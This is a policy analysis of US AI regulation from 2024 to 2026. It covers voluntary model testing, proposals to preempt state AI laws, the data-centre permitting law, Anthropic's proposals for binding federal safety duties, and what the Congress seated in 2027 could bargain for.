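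The Commerce Department's testing agreements are more specific. The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 let the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) examine their major new models before and after release. The department widened the arrangement in May 2026, but it remained voluntary. CAISI cannot stop a release or fine a developer that withholds a model from testing. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

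On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court or regulator can enforce it. A signatory that ignores it risks only losing the goodwill of the administration, which controls contracts, export licences and federal land.

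### What Congress can offer

Congress can bind developers by statute without their signatures, but a bill must pass both houses and then get either the president's approval or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The bargain is therefore mainly between politicians who want safety duties and politicians who want to help the industry. A concession to the industry can win votes from its supporters in Congress and weaken the developers' opposition.

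Preemption appeals to companies that operate in all 50 states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Few state laws so far regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. According to an Institute for Family Studies survey cited in Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, only 33 of the 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 did so. Much of preemption's value to developers must therefore come from blocking laws that states have not yet passed.

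The two existing laws that matter most for advanced models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal law that preempted them without replacing them would remove these binding duties.

### Preemption proposals since 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version would have imposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, while the Senate version used federal broadband money to persuade states not to regulate. Neither version would have replaced the state laws with federal safety duties. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill but withdrew it after strong public opposition, according to Commonplace.

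In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. An executive order cannot displace a valid state law by itself, and this one placed no safety duties on developers.

In March 2026, the White House followed with a four-page outline for legislation, which proposed some protections for children and creators. thezvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, welcomed parts of the outline but objected that it would override state laws where they matter most and replace them with "essentially nothing". The outline mentioned the gravest risks only as a national security concern and required no transparency from developers.

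By June the White House was openly offering to support three other measures if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The administration therefore valued preemption enough to support other legislation in exchange, but none of the three measures would require a developer to test or secure an advanced model.

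The same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the three-year preemption and included some reporting of safety incidents.

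After the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require developers to report more incidents and to meet disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

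| Proposal | Federal safety duties on developers | State laws displaced | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | None | Most AI regulation, for up to ten years | Preemption alone |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None directly | Lawsuits first, with a preemption law to follow |
| White House outline, March 2026 | None on catastrophic risks | Many, including those on advanced models | Preemption alone, as far as catastrophic risks are concerned |
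| Draft bill, June 2026 | Few, mostly existing programmes | AI laws, for three years | Both in one law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Incident reporting | AI laws, for three years | Both in one law |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | More incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits | Only less strict ones | Both in one law |

### Why the starting date matters

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer expects future state safety laws to cost it 350 and a single federal law replacing them to cost it 300. Supporting the federal law would save it 50. But if Congress preempts state laws first and promises to write federal duties later, the developer can avoid both costs, so it does best to lobby against the federal duties. Early preemption removes the threat of state regulation, which gave the developer a reason to support federal duties.

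Putting preemption and a testing duty in the same law solves only part of this problem, because preemption can take effect when the president signs, while the testing duty has no force until somebody has the staff to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this difficulty in its comments on a proposed framework that would make CAISI evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would do little more than delay the release. Congress could avoid this by starting preemption only when the testing body is working and ending it if the body stops.

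A three-year limit gives Congress some continuing leverage, much as paying in instalments does. Developers who want preemption renewed have a reason to show by the third year that the federal duties work. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states could not respond to new risks in the meantime. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety.

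Trahan's rewrite addresses Fiefia's objection by letting states pass stricter rules whenever they like. But it gives developers very little, because a company that obeys a strict federal law has usually done most of what a weaker state law requires, and California's rules would still apply if they were stricter. The rewrite therefore protects safety well but may win few votes from politicians who mainly want a single national standard. This could explain Obernolte's reluctance, though he may have other reasons.

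Alan Butler, who runs a privacy advocacy group, proposed to the same panel that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Developers could then have a common standard without the public losing protection. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell left the choice open in an outline for a law on advanced AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that such a law would help consumers and industry only if it displaced state rules.

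### The permitting law

Congress moved much faster on permits. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

The Act covers pipelines, power lines, wind farms, mines and factories as well as data centres. According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, agencies must in most cases decide within 120 days of completing an environmental review, and opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits against an approval. The Act also makes it harder for agencies to revoke a permit or change its terms once it is in effect, except in cases such as fraud, a violation of the law or an immediate threat to health, safety or the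 environment.

Data centres also have to pay for the electricity infrastructure they need. Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026) reports that the leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a centrist House group, called these the "toughest restrictions on data centers" when explaining their votes. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are less impressed, because utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs. The legal owner of a data centre is often a shell company, so households could end up paying if that company went bankrupt.

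Many large technology companies supported the bill, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) notes that the major AI developers avoided public statements on it. The developers got faster permits for the data centres and power plants they depend on without having to offer anything publicly in return.

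### Whether the permits could have bought safety duties

CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Democrats who voted against the bill thought their party should have waited for its new majorities in January and negotiated a better deal. They were mainly worried about environmental protections, but the same argument applies to AI safety, because Congress cannot offer faster permits again once it has granted them.

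The Democrats had enough votes to insist on their terms. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so three of the 15 Democratic senators who supported the bill could have stalled it if everyone else had voted the same way. In the House, the bill would have lost by 222 votes to 203 if the 46 Democrats who voted yes had voted no.

Supporters had good reasons not to wait. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat known for his work on climate change, expected the law to lower electricity bills, create more than 100,000 jobs and greatly reduce emissions. Representative Ritchie Torres argued that without it, natural gas would keep the permitting advantage it has had over renewable energy since 2005. Supporters also saw a rare chance to pass a law Congress had discussed for years. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, told WBJB that the bill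 may have passed because each side expected the kinds of project it favored to benefit.

Suppose the law is worth 500 to the public if Congress passes it now and 400 if it passes a year later, and that delay brings a one-in-five chance that it never passes. The expected value of waiting is then 320, which is 180 less than passing it now. If binding safety duties are worth 600, waiting makes sense only if it raises the chance of getting them by more than 30 percentage points. A gain that large looks unlikely, because Trump would still have had a veto in 2027 and has said he will not allow "robust regulation" of AI.

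Delaying the whole bill would also have hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Solar farms and transmission lines benefit from the bill too, although Senator Ed Markey, who voted against it, called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres. The Democrats could have used their leverage better by seeking a condition on data centres alone. Congress could have given the fast timetable to a very large AI data centre only if the companies training models there accepted government testing and protected their model weights. The rule about electricity costs shows that Congress was willing to treat data centres differently from other projects when voters cared enough.

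The new Congress could still require testing and security at future data centres, but it would have less to offer in return. Under the new limits on revocation, any data centre that gets its permits first will keep them, and refusing safety testing is not one of the listed exceptions. Opponents of the law object to these limits because the limits also prevent a later president from reversing Trump's approvals.

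### Developers that want binding rules

Anthropic has proposed binding rules in the most detail. In June 2026, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because little else had seemed possible, and that these were not enough. His company published a framework for legislation alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, developers would have to:

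- publish a risk report at least every six months,
- report serious security incidents within 15 days,
- hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them,
- meet security requirements for model weights.

The government could block risky models and fine companies for false statements. Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

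The framework accepts preemption only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the state rules they replace. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Under these terms, developers could not get relief from state safety laws until they had binding federal duties.

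In the autumn Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had written to put the framework into law. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could request an order to block a model, and only a federal court in Washington could grant it. Anthropic defended the bill as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June.

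These limits would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they would make the power to block a model hard to use. Officials would need convincing evidence of a disaster that had not happened yet, and today's tests may not provide it. A Commerce Department that opposed regulation could also decline to go to court, and nobody else could go in its place. After the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general issued subpoenas and, in California, sued OpenAI. A federal law would be a more credible threat if it let them request a blocking order too.

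Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for five elements in any law:

| Element | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use of an advanced model, as well as before release |
| Testing | Mandatory tests by a government agency or licensed outside organisation, with power to block training or release |
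| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly the access of an employee |
| Limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors |
| Pace of progress | A halt to training or use if abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |

Amodei would let the government block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). That standard is vaguer than the draft bill's and would cover many more cases. He wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would let states pass stricter rules, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for the harm they cause.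 He is therefore not asking for a single national standard or protection from lawsuits in return for the duties.

He does want Congress to block the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. These controls would make it easier for American developers to slow down, because Chinese rivals would gain less from the delay. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, so Anthropic may get them before any safety duties exist. Congress has its own reasons to pass them, as it does with the permitting law.

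Anthropic's conduct shows why it wants rules for everyone. It plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to help with research on future ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A longer delay puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals carry on, and Amodei warns that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. A law would reduce that disadvantage. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its rivals had to make larger changes than it did, but that would not make the duties less useful to the public.

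OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* calls Amodei's proposal more detailed and explicit than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports an objection from safety experts that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI systems too powerful for people to control, and their bill would offer developers nothing in exchange.

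### What the new Congress changes

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need four Republican votes to end debate on an AI bill in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

Specialists disagree about whether those votes could be found. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules.

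The Democrats can offer Trump preemption, which he has wanted since 2025 and cannot get without them. They could propose a single national standard for advanced models that matches the strictest state laws, and let it displace those laws only once CAISI or another body can enforce it. Trump might still refuse, since his own outline contained no such duties. If the Democrats instead agreed to preemption in return for online child safety laws, as the White House proposed in June, they would give up the best concession they could offer in exchange for AI safety rules.

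The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes several ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could start with measures that already have wide support in both parties, such as better protection of model weights against theft by China. He thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports might also have supermajority support. Committees can question developers under oath about their tests, which requires no new law. Senators can also hold up nominees for jobs that involve AI.

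Congress could attach other measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as those that fund the government or the armed forces. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund CAISI properly. Congress can safely pay for this in advance, because the money would go to the testers and not strengthen the developers' bargaining position. Early funding would also shorten the gap between preemption and working safety tests if the two sides later agreed on a law.
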